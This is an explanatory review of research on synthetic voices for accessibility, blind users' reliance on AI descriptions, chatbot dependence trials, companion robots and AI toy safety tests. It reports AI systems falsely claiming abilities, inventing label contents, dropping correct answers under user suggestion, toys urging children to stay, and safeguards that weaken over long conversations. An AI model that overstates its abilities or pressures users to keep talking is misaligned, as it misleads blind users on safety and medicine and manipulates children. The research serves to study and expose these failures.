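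Many dyslexic people can look at the words while they listen, so a voice at a comfortable reading speed might suit them better than one built for 500 words a minute. *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility* (2025) cites a comparison of how well dyslexic students understand synthetic and natural speech, but one comparison isn't enough to show which of today's voices is best for hours of study.

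Papadopoulos and Koustriava cite studies that found synthetic speech harder to understand than natural speech, including one from 1997 on people with intellectual disabilities. Synthesis has improved so much since then that the 1997 finding is weak evidence about current voices. This gap in the evidence matters because people who struggle both to read and to follow unclear speech may depend on a good voice more than anyone.

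### Clear, natural and humanlike speech

Researchers often treat "natural" and "humanlike" as the same thing. RNIB's survey defined naturalness as sounding "pleasantly human-like", and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) describes a theory that measures it by how far a voice departs from a typical human one. For access, it is more useful to separate three properties:

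- **Clear speech** lets the listener identify the words correctly at the speed they use.
- **Natural phrasing** puts stress, pauses and changes of pitch where the meaning calls for them.
- **Humanlike expression** adds what makes a voice sound like a living person, such as breaths, hesitations, warmth and excitement.

A fully humanlike voice normally has natural phrasing, but it may be unclear, as human speech is when someone mumbles. The speech synthesizer Eloquence doesn't sound like a person, yet it can be clear at speeds no human could reach.

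People can also prefer a voice they find less human. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had listeners compare synthetic voices with each other and with human actors. Listeners chose the synthetic voice over the actor 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, but 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. For the most preferred system, the second figure was 49%. Listeners also tended to favour faster speech. However, *The Human Takes It All* (2020) found that people rated more humanlike synthetic voices as more likable and less eerie.

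The table gives a judgment of what each task requires, based on the listening tests and on users' accounts.

| Task | Clear speech | Natural phrasing | Humanlike expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a phone or computer as an experienced screen-reader user | Essential, at high speed and without delay | Minor benefit | Unnecessary, and sometimes distracting |
| Learning to use a screen reader | Essential, at near-normal speed | Helpful | Possibly reassuring |
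| Reading books and long articles | Essential | Helpful, because it reduces effort | Optional, and many prefer a calm voice |
| Following a described documentary | Essential | Helpful | Minor benefit |
| Following described drama or sport | Essential | Helpful | Important for enjoyment |
| Hearing an AI assistant's answer | Essential, especially for names and numbers | Probably helpful in long answers | No clear evidence of a need |

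Enjoyment is part of access to a film, since a blind viewer who gets every fact about a thriller but none of the suspense misses part of what other viewers experience. The need to convey suspense gives an AI assistant no reason to sound excited or simulate breathing when it reads out a bus timetable or a medicine label.

That last row has the weakest evidence, because most of these tests used screen readers, passages and films instead of conversations with an assistant. They also included no false advice, so they can't show whether blind people trust AI too much. The most useful missing experiment would compare two equally clear voices with the same natural phrasing, one with breaths, hesitations and emotion and one that is audibly a machine. If people understood both equally well and found them equally easy to listen to for hours, designers could make a voice sound less like a person without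 making it harder to use.

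## Studies of blind people's reliance on spoken AI descriptions

Blind people sometimes accept AI descriptions that are wrong. A humanlike voice may be part of the reason, and so may the difficulty of checking a description without sight. Studies of how blind people use AI help weigh these explanations, although none compares two voices.

### Nine tasks with ChatGPT's live video chat

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed people using a system with a very humanlike voice. The system, which OpenAI released in December 2024, lets users point a phone camera at something and talk with ChatGPT about it.

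Six of the eight participants were blind and two had low vision. Their ages ranged from 18 to the early seventies, and all but one already used apps that describe the visual world. In four of the nine tasks, they examined objects, for example to find the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. In the other five, they explored unfamiliar places, looking for an umbrella, an elevator or a sheltered bench. Two researchers went with them for safety.

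ChatGPT did well when the answer was clearly visible. It picked out the right chocolate bar and told one participant how to tilt a label to reduce glare. But it also guessed when information was missing. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her when there was none, and sent another toward a wooden door because buildings often have elevators in such places. When a participant asked for the ingredients printed on two spice bottles, it listed what those seasonings usually contain.

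ChatGPT also said it could do things it could not. It agreed to tell one man when a bottle's main label came into view, but said nothing as he slowly rotated the bottle. Another man suspected that it checked the camera view only when he asked a question. ChatGPT told him it could describe the scene as he moved, but it said nothing while he panned the camera around the room. A third participant asked eighteen times whether it could see an umbrella.

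Participants said the system felt like a person because of its cheerful, realistic voice and easy conversation. A sighted helper who agrees to watch for a label keeps watching, so it was reasonable to expect the system to do so too. One participant said the humanlike manner gave users a "false sense of security". ChatGPT also encouraged people with phrases like "You're almost there!" while misdirecting them. A warning not to use it for navigation or safety decisions flashed on the screen, but screen readers could not read it aloud.

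These false promises would be misleading in any voice, though a humanlike one may have made them more convincing. All eight participants heard a humanlike voice, so the study can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words. Several participants became distrustful once they noticed mistakes, and one said she would always put safety above convenience. Newer voice models may make fewer of these errors.

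### Wrong captions read by a screen reader

Blind people trusted wrong computer-generated descriptions before AI voices sounded as human as they do now. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with computer-generated image captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions included a statement of how confident the software was.

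One tweet from Hillary Clinton said that opponents might claim "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described it, with low confidence, as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of this by imagining an older man on the skateboard. Another tweet linked to an article about gay rights in Italy. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption mentioned a person holding a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that the person might be a gay tennis player.

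People's stated trust did not match their behavior. The participant who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and always asked her daughter about a photo before sharing it, yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one.

Participants listened through VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, on their own phones and usually with their own settings. Over-reliance can therefore occur without a conversational, humanlike voice, though such a voice could make it worse.

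MacLeod and colleagues then tested 100 visually impaired people online, who rated their trust in captions on a three-point scale. Captions that suited the tweet averaged 2.0 and captions that clashed with it averaged 1.9, although all the clashing captions were at least partly wrong. Wording that stressed the chance of error lowered trust in the clashing captions from 2.0 to 1.8. However, the researchers appear to have treated about 400 ratings from 100 people as independent, which would make the evidence for this drop weaker than it looks.

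Neither study included sighted people. Pictures on social media often have only a loose connection to the text, so a sighted person who heard the captions without seeing the pictures might also have invented a link. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) cites an experiment in which wrong output from a computer vision system harmed blind users' understanding so much that human help could not fully repair it.

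### How blind people check and contest descriptions

Many blind users know that AI makes mistakes and have developed ways to catch them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, most of whom used older image-recognition apps. Several advised beginners to try an app first on things they already knew. In a familiar bar, one participant had tested Be My AI, which describes photos and answers questions about them. The app listed brands that the bar did not sell.

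Other checks rely on touch and sound. One person could tell canned beans from corn by shaking the can, and another knew from the fabric that a shirt was lavender, not light blue. Someone called an office phone number to check it and reached the school counselor instead.

Users can catch some errors from context, but not others. A user who hears a web address end in "dot corn" knows that it should be "dot com". But when an app read "10/01" as October 1st instead of January 10th, nothing sounded wrong.

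People also compare answers across several photos or apps. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of six interviewees took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. Matching answers are some evidence but not proof, because an AI can repeat the same mistake. Conflicting answers may not help much either. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and still did not know what was in the room.

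The easiest check is to question the AI, but neither a changed answer nor a repeated one is good evidence of what the camera shows. Sakib and colleagues' interviewees liked questioning the AI, and when one asked whether a shirt was really red, it corrected itself to maroon. But in Chang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT correctly identified a spray as ruby grapefruit, then changed its answer when the user asked if it might be peppermint citrus. With one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants, Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole and kept doing so after the user suggested the right answer.

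Some users also blame themselves when a description is wrong. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees put failures down to poor lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance. This is often sensible, but it can keep trust in the AI high after the AI has made a mistake.

Blind users' reliance on AI may also depend on how much they think it knows. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. Sakib and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some blind users see the tools as authorities and overlook their tendency to invent things. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people follow ChatGPT's advice more when they consider it intelligent. The effect doesn't require a humanlike voice.

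### The cost of checking

Blind people may follow more wrong descriptions than sighted people who trust the AI equally, because checking can take them longer. Suppose an AI misidentifies one can in twenty, and opening the wrong can wastes ten minutes. Checking would then save an average of half a minute per can, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. A sighted person can read the label in two seconds, so checking saves time. A blind person who needs five minutes to reach a helper would do better to accept the description.

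If this explains over-reliance, making checks easier should reduce it even when the voice stays the same. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) came close to testing this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. They gave 15 blind and low-vision screen-reader users up to four minutes per image to find unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine images. For some images, participants got a single description. For others, they got a list of nine descriptions from three AI models. For the rest, they got a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed, and a description that combined them.

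| Presentation | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Single description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary and combined description | 2.62 | 3.93 |

The researchers varied the presentation, not the voice, so this is good evidence that easier comparison makes people more sceptical. The share of reports that were false alarms fell from 5 of 24 with single descriptions to 13 of 118 with the summaries, so participants did not simply become suspicious of everything. However, nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so the nearly fivefold rise in reports exaggerates how much better people became at catching a given mistake. The researchers also chose difficult images and told participants to look for problems, and people rarely check every description that way at home.

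Before the test, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, but they rated the single descriptions of these difficult images at 5.78. As with the Twitter captions, people were more sceptical of AI in general than of the specific descriptions they were given.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a system that lets people explore an image in layers by touch. Blind participants who used it became more sceptical of AI errors than when they only read captions.

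Blind people may also be more susceptible to a persuasive voice when they have no good way to check a description against the object, because they then have to judge it by how it sounds. In Chen and colleagues' test, 13 of the 24 complaints about single descriptions concerned missing detail and five concerned uncertain language. A confident human voice might reassure listeners in the same way as plenty of detail. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants worried that people would believe an AI more readily "because it sounds human rather than a robot".

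### Reading a medicine label

An assistant might read the strength on a medicine bottle as 8 mg instead of 6 mg. Chen and colleagues mention confusing 6 and 8 as a typical error. The table compares the available checks and roughly how long each takes.

| Check | Cost to a sighted user | Cost to a blind user | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | A few seconds | Usually impossible, unless someone has added a braille label | Very little, if the print is clear |
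| Feel or shake the bottle | A few seconds | A few seconds | The strength and the dose |
| Scan the barcode | Less than a minute, but rarely needed | Up to several minutes to find it | Instructions for the individual patient |
| Take more photos or try another app | A minute or more, but rarely needed | Several minutes, turning the bottle each time | A mistake that the AI repeats or both apps make |
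| Ask a sighted person or a pharmacist | Several minutes, but rarely needed | Minutes or hours, with some loss of privacy and sometimes a fee | An occasional human mistake |

The quick checks help a blind person tell one bottle from another, but they don't confirm the dose. A blind person with a new prescription can't read the label with a magnifier, as a low-vision user might, or remember the strength from years of taking the medicine.

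Even moderately difficult checks can be frustrating. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study had to keep turning a round prescription bottle so that the app could read it, and another spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a drink. Be My Eyes connects users to sighted volunteers for free, but a volunteer may not always be available. Aira employs trained helpers, and Chang and colleagues put its price at $65 a month.

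Partly correct answers are especially dangerous. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) found that blind and low-vision people encountered partly correct product captions more often than completely invented ones. Some of the partly correct captions described garlic powder as turmeric or frozen shrimp as chicken. If an assistant names a medicine correctly but then gives the wrong strength, the user has more reason to believe the error.

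Blind users often say they take more care with AI descriptions of medicine. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues would double-check a medicine but did not care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. For medication labels, participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) found a similar preference for human help with medical and financial matters among 19 blind and low-vision people.

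This strategy is sensible, but as Dey and colleagues point out, it works only if people know in advance which questions are risky. Someone who asks what is in a bottle may expect to hear "vitamins" and not think of it as a medical question. Users also value not having to ask for help with every small task, so telling them to always ask a person would make the AI much less useful.

### Testing the voice separately

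Interviews are a good way to learn how people check AI descriptions, but they can't show how often people over-rely on them, because people can't report mistakes they never noticed. The woman who said she always checked photos before sharing them also shows why stated habits are a poor substitute for observation. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) lists constantly changing capabilities among the problems blind users face, so a person whose checking habits are based on one version's weaknesses may be unprepared for the next version.

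The samples are also small and may favour experienced users. Dey and colleagues chose their interviewees partly for how much they used AI. Their study shares two authors with Sakib and colleagues' study, and both teams recruited mainly through the same organisation, so some people may have taken part in both. Small task studies can miss common problems. Even if none of eight participants made a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as three in ten.

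A better experiment would give blind people the same descriptions in a humanlike and a machine-like voice. The voices would need to be equally clear, fast and unfamiliar, since many people have used their own screen-reader voice for years. Participants might sort 100 sealed packages, hearing 50 descriptions in each voice, ten of them wrong, and earn money for each package they sorted correctly. About 40 participants would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often people accepted wrong descriptions, but more would be needed if the voice affected some people much more than others.

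The experimenters should also vary how long checking takes. For half of the packages, participants could get a reliable answer from a sighted helper at once, and for the other half they would wait several minutes. A group of sighted people who could not see the packages would show whether blindness itself made a difference. If the humanlike voice increased mistakes only when help was slow, quicker help could protect people without taking away a voice they liked. The case for changing the voice would be much stronger if the voice increased mistakes even when help was immediate.

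## Trials and field studies over weeks of use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial with ChatGPT to study effects that take time to develop, such as emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with data from ordinary users.

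### The OpenAI–MIT trial

The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, and 981 of them completed the trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions:

- **Text:** ChatGPT with its usual personality.
- **Neutral voice:** ChatGPT with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient" whatever the user's mood.
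- **Engaging voice:** ChatGPT with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology.

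The trial can't isolate the effect of a humanlike sound. Both voice versions used the same two humanlike voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding, and there was no machine-like voice for comparison. The instructions for the voice versions changed the words as well as the intonation. The text version had no special instructions, so it also differed from the voice versions in personality.

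Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socializing (how many relatives and friends they had seen or could confide in), emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence questionnaire included statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". The problematic use questionnaire included items on losing sleep and failing to cut down.

OpenAI had an interest in the results, and four of the trial's eleven authors worked there. The team preregistered its main questions, but the trial had no comparison group that went without AI. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

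### Less dependence with voice, but worse results with heavy use

The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender, kind of conversation and daily use. The last column shows the change associated with one standard deviation more daily use, or roughly 2.7 minutes.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | More daily use |
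|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socializing (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

With time of use held constant, both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, but the differences were small. The largest, 0.114 points of dependence, equals a move of about half a step towards "disagree" on one of the questionnaire's five statements.

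Yet people who used the neutral voice a lot socialized less and had more problematic use than people who typed a lot. The table differs because it describes people with average use. At that level, neutral-voice users scored 0.027 points lower than text users on problematic use in the researchers' more detailed model. Each extra 2.7 minutes a day was associated with a rise of 0.032 points for text users and 0.060 for neutral-voice users, so the two groups scored the same at about eight minutes a day, and neutral-voice users scored higher above that. On socializing, the two groups were about level at average use, but at nearly 11 minutes a day neutral-voice users scored about 0.1 points lower. The engaging voice showed no such pattern.

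One possible reason is that the chatbot gave less support when it used the neutral voice. Software classified 12.6% of its messages in that voice as missing a chance to encourage the user, compared with 8.3% in the engaging voice. A neutral voice may not protect people who already use a chatbot heavily.

### Why time of use complicates the results

The researchers randomized the version of ChatGPT but not how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, then holding time constant excludes from the estimate part of the harm the trial was meant to detect.

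It also makes the groups less comparable. Six minutes of use a day is typical in the engaging-voice group, but only unusually keen users in the text group spend that long with ChatGPT. If keen users tend to be more dependent anyway, text will appear to cause more dependence even if text and voice have the same effect.

Adding back the effect of extra time spent gives a rough estimate of the engaging voice's total effect on dependence. Its users spent about 1.8 minutes more a day than text users, which corresponds in the table to about 0.07 more points of dependence. That shrinks the benefit from 0.11 points to about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error makes an average rise of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. This is fairly good evidence against a large average harm from voice over the last three weeks of the trial. It doesn't cover the first week, because the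 researchers took their starting measure of dependence at the end of that week.

Heavy use is also linked to worse outcomes, but the link may arise because using ChatGPT makes people withdraw from others or because people who are withdrawing turn to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialized less at the start went on to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the difference in socializing existed before the study. The researchers estimated time spent from messages, and their average for text is below the five minutes a day they required of participants, so they may have underestimated how long people spent typing.

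Some of the p-values are probably too small. The published table lists 981 observations, but its 4,896 degrees of freedom imply about five rows of data per person. Fang and colleagues appear to have counted each final score five times, which would make the margins of error less than half the correct size. After a correction, the engaging voice's link with lower dependence remains significant (p is about 0.01), as do all the links with daily use. The voices' links with lower loneliness are no longer significant, and neither are the neutral voice's worse results with heavy use (p is about 0.17). In the researchers' other main analysis, which used the weekly scores, neither voice had a significant effect on any outcome. The contradiction between the results for average and heavy use may therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

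Another concern is that more than 60% of those who enrolled did not finish or did not meet the researchers' conditions. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring, but people who disliked their assigned version may still have left.

### People who choose to talk

Phang and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotional conversation, such as affection or seeking support, in 398,707 ChatGPT conversations outside the trial. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text users had the most emotional conversations. People who want emotional conversation probably choose voice, so a company that looked only at its own usage data could easily mistake a difference between users for an effect of the voice.

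Ordinary users also showed these signs slightly more often with ChatGPT's older voice mode, which read out written answers, than with the newer one, which generated speech directly. One would expect the opposite if more lifelike conversation were the cause, although the newer mode had only just come out and people may not have been used to it.

Averages can hide harm to a few people. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the newer voice mode rarely or never showed any given sign, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most became significantly more dependent, had significantly more problematic use, and socialized less. The most common combination in that group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is also the closest to how people use a talking chatbot at home.

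### Which users fared worse

People who were more dependent after the first week also tended to be more dependent at the end, but they ended less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Under the model, a person who began at 3 out of 5 would finish about 0.3 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, while someone who began at 1 would finish about 0.06 points lower. This comparison also holds time of use constant, so it is weak evidence that an expressive voice helps dependent people, but it does not support the idea that such a voice is especially bad for them.

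Practical conversation was not necessarily safer than personal conversation. For someone who began with a problematic-use score of 2 out of 5, the model predicts a final score about 0.23 points higher with non-personal prompts than with a free choice of topic. Unlike many of the trial's results, this difference remains clearly significant after correcting for the repeated rows.

Fang and colleagues also explored which personal characteristics were associated with worse outcomes. Participants were more dependent at the end of the trial if they had previously used companion chatbots such as Character.ai (a coefficient of 0.12), trusted ChatGPT more (0.13) or saw it as a friend (0.04). People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end (0.11), but not reliably more dependent. Loneliness at the start did not predict dependence after accounting for the other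 characteristics.

Participants who thought they understood AI well became slightly more dependent (0.06). Those who rated ChatGPT as more humanlike or natural were no more dependent than others. Seeing a chatbot as a friend seems to matter more for dependence than seeing it as humanlike.

These results are better for suggesting hypotheses than for screening users. The researchers measured trust and friendship at the end, so these feelings may result from dependence. They also tested 47 predictors against four outcomes, which would produce about nine "significant" results by chance alone.

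The trial provided no evidence that age affected dependence. The paper's text says that older participants became more dependent, but the coefficient in its table is 0.02, with an equally large standard error. Among these adults, experience with companion chatbots and attitudes to ChatGPT predicted dependence better than age did. But only 112 participants were 56 or older, and none were children. The published participant data do not cover disability, so the trial can't show whether blind or otherwise disabled people face a different risk. Age may matter more with other systems. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which the effects of AI companions varied with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

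### Longer studies of AI companions

A comparison group without AI can change how habit-forming a chatbot appears. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had people either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

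People who wanted more social connection anthropomorphized Replika more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. This fits the three-factor theory, in which wanting company makes people more likely to see a mind in a machine. But the researchers did not vary how human Replika seemed, so they can't show that a more humanlike design would have larger effects.

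Newer long-term work concentrates on companionship and motives, not voice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines which motives for social and emotional use precede problematic use. It also cites research in which people turned to AI companions out of loneliness and then withdrew further from other people. A six-month trial that gave lonely adults AI companions with different voices could show whether the voice affects that cycle, but it would need a group without AI to show whether the companion causes it.

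### Voice assistants in older adults' homes

Interviews can show what people would miss about a device. Pradhan, Chopra and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 voice-assistant users aged 65 to 83 for *Understanding entangled human-technology-world relations*. Nearly all used Amazon's Alexa, and most had owned their device for more than two years. The study had no comparison group. A US government institute for research on disability and independent living funded it.

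One participant with low vision had lived with his wife for 53 years and was then alone. He sometimes said good morning to Alexa because he needed to hear a voice, and said that with Alexa he did not live alone. A blind participant felt "bereft" when the internet failed and Alexa stopped talking, because the assistant was involved in so much of daily life.

That distress could be a sign of emotional dependence, but a blind person who loses Alexa may also lose the easiest way to check the time, follow a recipe or look something up. The questionnaire in the OpenAI–MIT trial included the statement "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". A blind person who uses AI to read their post might agree for practical reasons. Researchers who gave this questionnaire to blind and sighted people could therefore mistake practical need for emotional dependence. To separate the two, they could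 replace the assistant for a week with a plain-sounding one that did the same jobs, and ask whether people still missed the original.

Other participants valued Alexa for helping them do things with a spouse or a service dog. One woman set reminders on her husband's device in his assisted-living home, which she called "a way to nag him without being there". One man's service dog had learned to fetch his medicine when Alexa announced "Go get it" each day. These accounts come from people who chose to keep using the device, so people who found it useless or upsetting are missing.

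*Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, 2025) reports a 12-week randomized trial with 50 adults, about 79 years old on average, who lived alone and had chronic pain. The trial was supported by Great Plains IDeA-CTR, a programme linked to the US National Institutes of Health. Everyone had an Alexa device that offered morning and evening routines of meditation, games, music and jokes. One group got a standard greeting and a fixed programme, while the other was greeted by name and could choose activities they liked. The trial had no group without Alexa.

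People with the personalised version started 75% of the possible routines, compared with 60% in the standard group. Both groups heard the same Alexa voice, so friendlier wording and a choice of activities can increase use without any change in sound. Shade did not measure dependence and treated more use as a success, whereas in the OpenAI–MIT trial more use was associated with worse outcomes. Starting a meditation twice a day does not suggest dependence, so researchers can learn little from usage figures unless they also know what people are doing and what they have given up to do it.

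In the trial, participants who were more extraverted started more routines, so heavy users of a voice assistant are not always withdrawn people using it in place of company. But the trial excluded people with memory loss, and 44 of its 50 participants were women.

### ElliQ and other companion robots

ElliQ is a lamp-like tabletop robot that starts conversations instead of waiting for a command. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it to reduce loneliness in older people. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of users who had received the robot through 15 programmes, some of which paid the company for the service. The paper's co-authors include company staff, and the survey had no comparison group.

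Of the 278 ElliQ users who received the survey, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents had. If none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, the share among all 278 users would be about 50%. The robot also presented the survey, and someone who thinks of it as a friend may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped.

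The company's own figure is higher. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* reports that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents to what appears to be the same survey. The company may have counted weaker answers. In Broadbent and colleagues' paper, the share reporting a better quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when "somewhat better" is included. New York State's Office for the Aging also reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, some of whom were in the larger survey. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, repeats this as a 95% reduction in loneliness. That wording suggests that loneliness itself fell by 95%, but the figure could instead be the share of users who felt at least somewhat less lonely, which would be a much weaker result.

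Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomized trial comparing ElliQ with something else. MedPath lists one such trial, sponsored by the Canadian research and care centre Baycrest, as completed. Its stated outcomes include loneliness, mood and quality of life, but not distress at losing the robot, which matters because many early users came to see ElliQ as a friend and a programme that lends it out may have to take it back.

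A randomized trial offers stronger evidence that a talking robot can reduce loneliness, although people wrote most of what this robot said. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) assigned lonely older adults in and around Tokyo to either four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or no robot. The companies SECOM and DeNA ran the service. Among the 68 people who finished, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group on a scale from 20 to 80 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). The benefit is probably real but smaller than the seven points the researchers considered meaningful when planning the trial.

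Trained operators read each participant's messages and wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot spoke. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The benefit may therefore have come from human attention, and an AI that wrote its own replies might not provide the same benefit.

Other results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study in which loneliness and depression improved more among 30 older adults with an AI care robot than among 30 without one. In a study of another robot, Hyodol, the changes were not statistically significant. None of these robot studies compared a humanlike voice with a machine-like one, so any comfort the robots gave may not have depended on their sounding human.

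### Smart speakers in homes with children

None of these trials included children, and the results may not apply to them. Adults in the OpenAI–MIT trial decided alone how long to chat, while children often share a smart speaker with parents who can limit its use, correct its answers or join in. Pradhan and colleagues cite *Parenting with Alexa*, a 2020 study by Beneteau and colleagues, among research suggesting that voice assistants can change how family members talk to each other. A child might become attached to the device, but might also enjoy it mainly as something to do with a sibling.

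Questionnaires about emotional dependence would not work with a five-year-old, so researchers could instead give families the same assistant with either a humanlike or a machine-like voice for two months. They could then take it away for a week and ask parents to record what the child missed. A child who asks where Alexa has gone and whether she is lonely, rather than just asking for the songs back, may have lost something closer to a friend than a music player.

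## Product tests and reports of harm

Consumer groups and journalists have found AI toys on sale that tell users where to find knives or describe sex in detail. Almost all of these failures were in what the toys said, which would have been the same in a less humanlike voice.

### The toys that PIRG tested in 2025

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four talking toys to test for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test. The others were Grok, Curio's stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 (unrelated to xAI's chatbot); Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10; and Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear with no stated age range.

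The researchers asked the toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in sessions lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature topics, short sessions | Mature topics, long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Still refused to discuss some topics, such as weapons |
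| Miko 3 | Plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most |
| Kumma | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex explicitly |

Kumma gave its worst answers in the long sessions, when it was running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A researcher would introduce one sexual topic, and the bear would go into detail and add new topics of its own. Asking each toy five quick questions would have missed most of this. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. They also quote OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations.

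Miko 3's poor memory gave it some protection against drifting conversations. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, the toy could not recall it. A toy that remembers more makes a better companion, but its conversations can also drift further.

Some toys also discouraged users from leaving. When a researcher asked Miko 3, "Can I go now?", it showed a scared expression, shook its body and suggested another activity. When a researcher said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video, but Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company intended this to keep children there. When asked how it would feel if the user left, the toy said it would be very sad, though this question, unlike the other two prompts, invited an emotional answer.

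Parents would have had trouble noticing heavy use. Miko's app reported 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. A paid setting meant to limit use to 30 minutes a day did not enforce that limit.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates children's media, argues that AI toys create emotional attachment by design and can make children dependent. In its poll, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% did not. The PIRG tests show that a toy may plead with a child to stay. Because adults did the testing, the results can't show how attached a child would become.

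### The 2026 tests and the British findings

PIRG tested seven toys the following year. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters again became less reliable as conversations went on.

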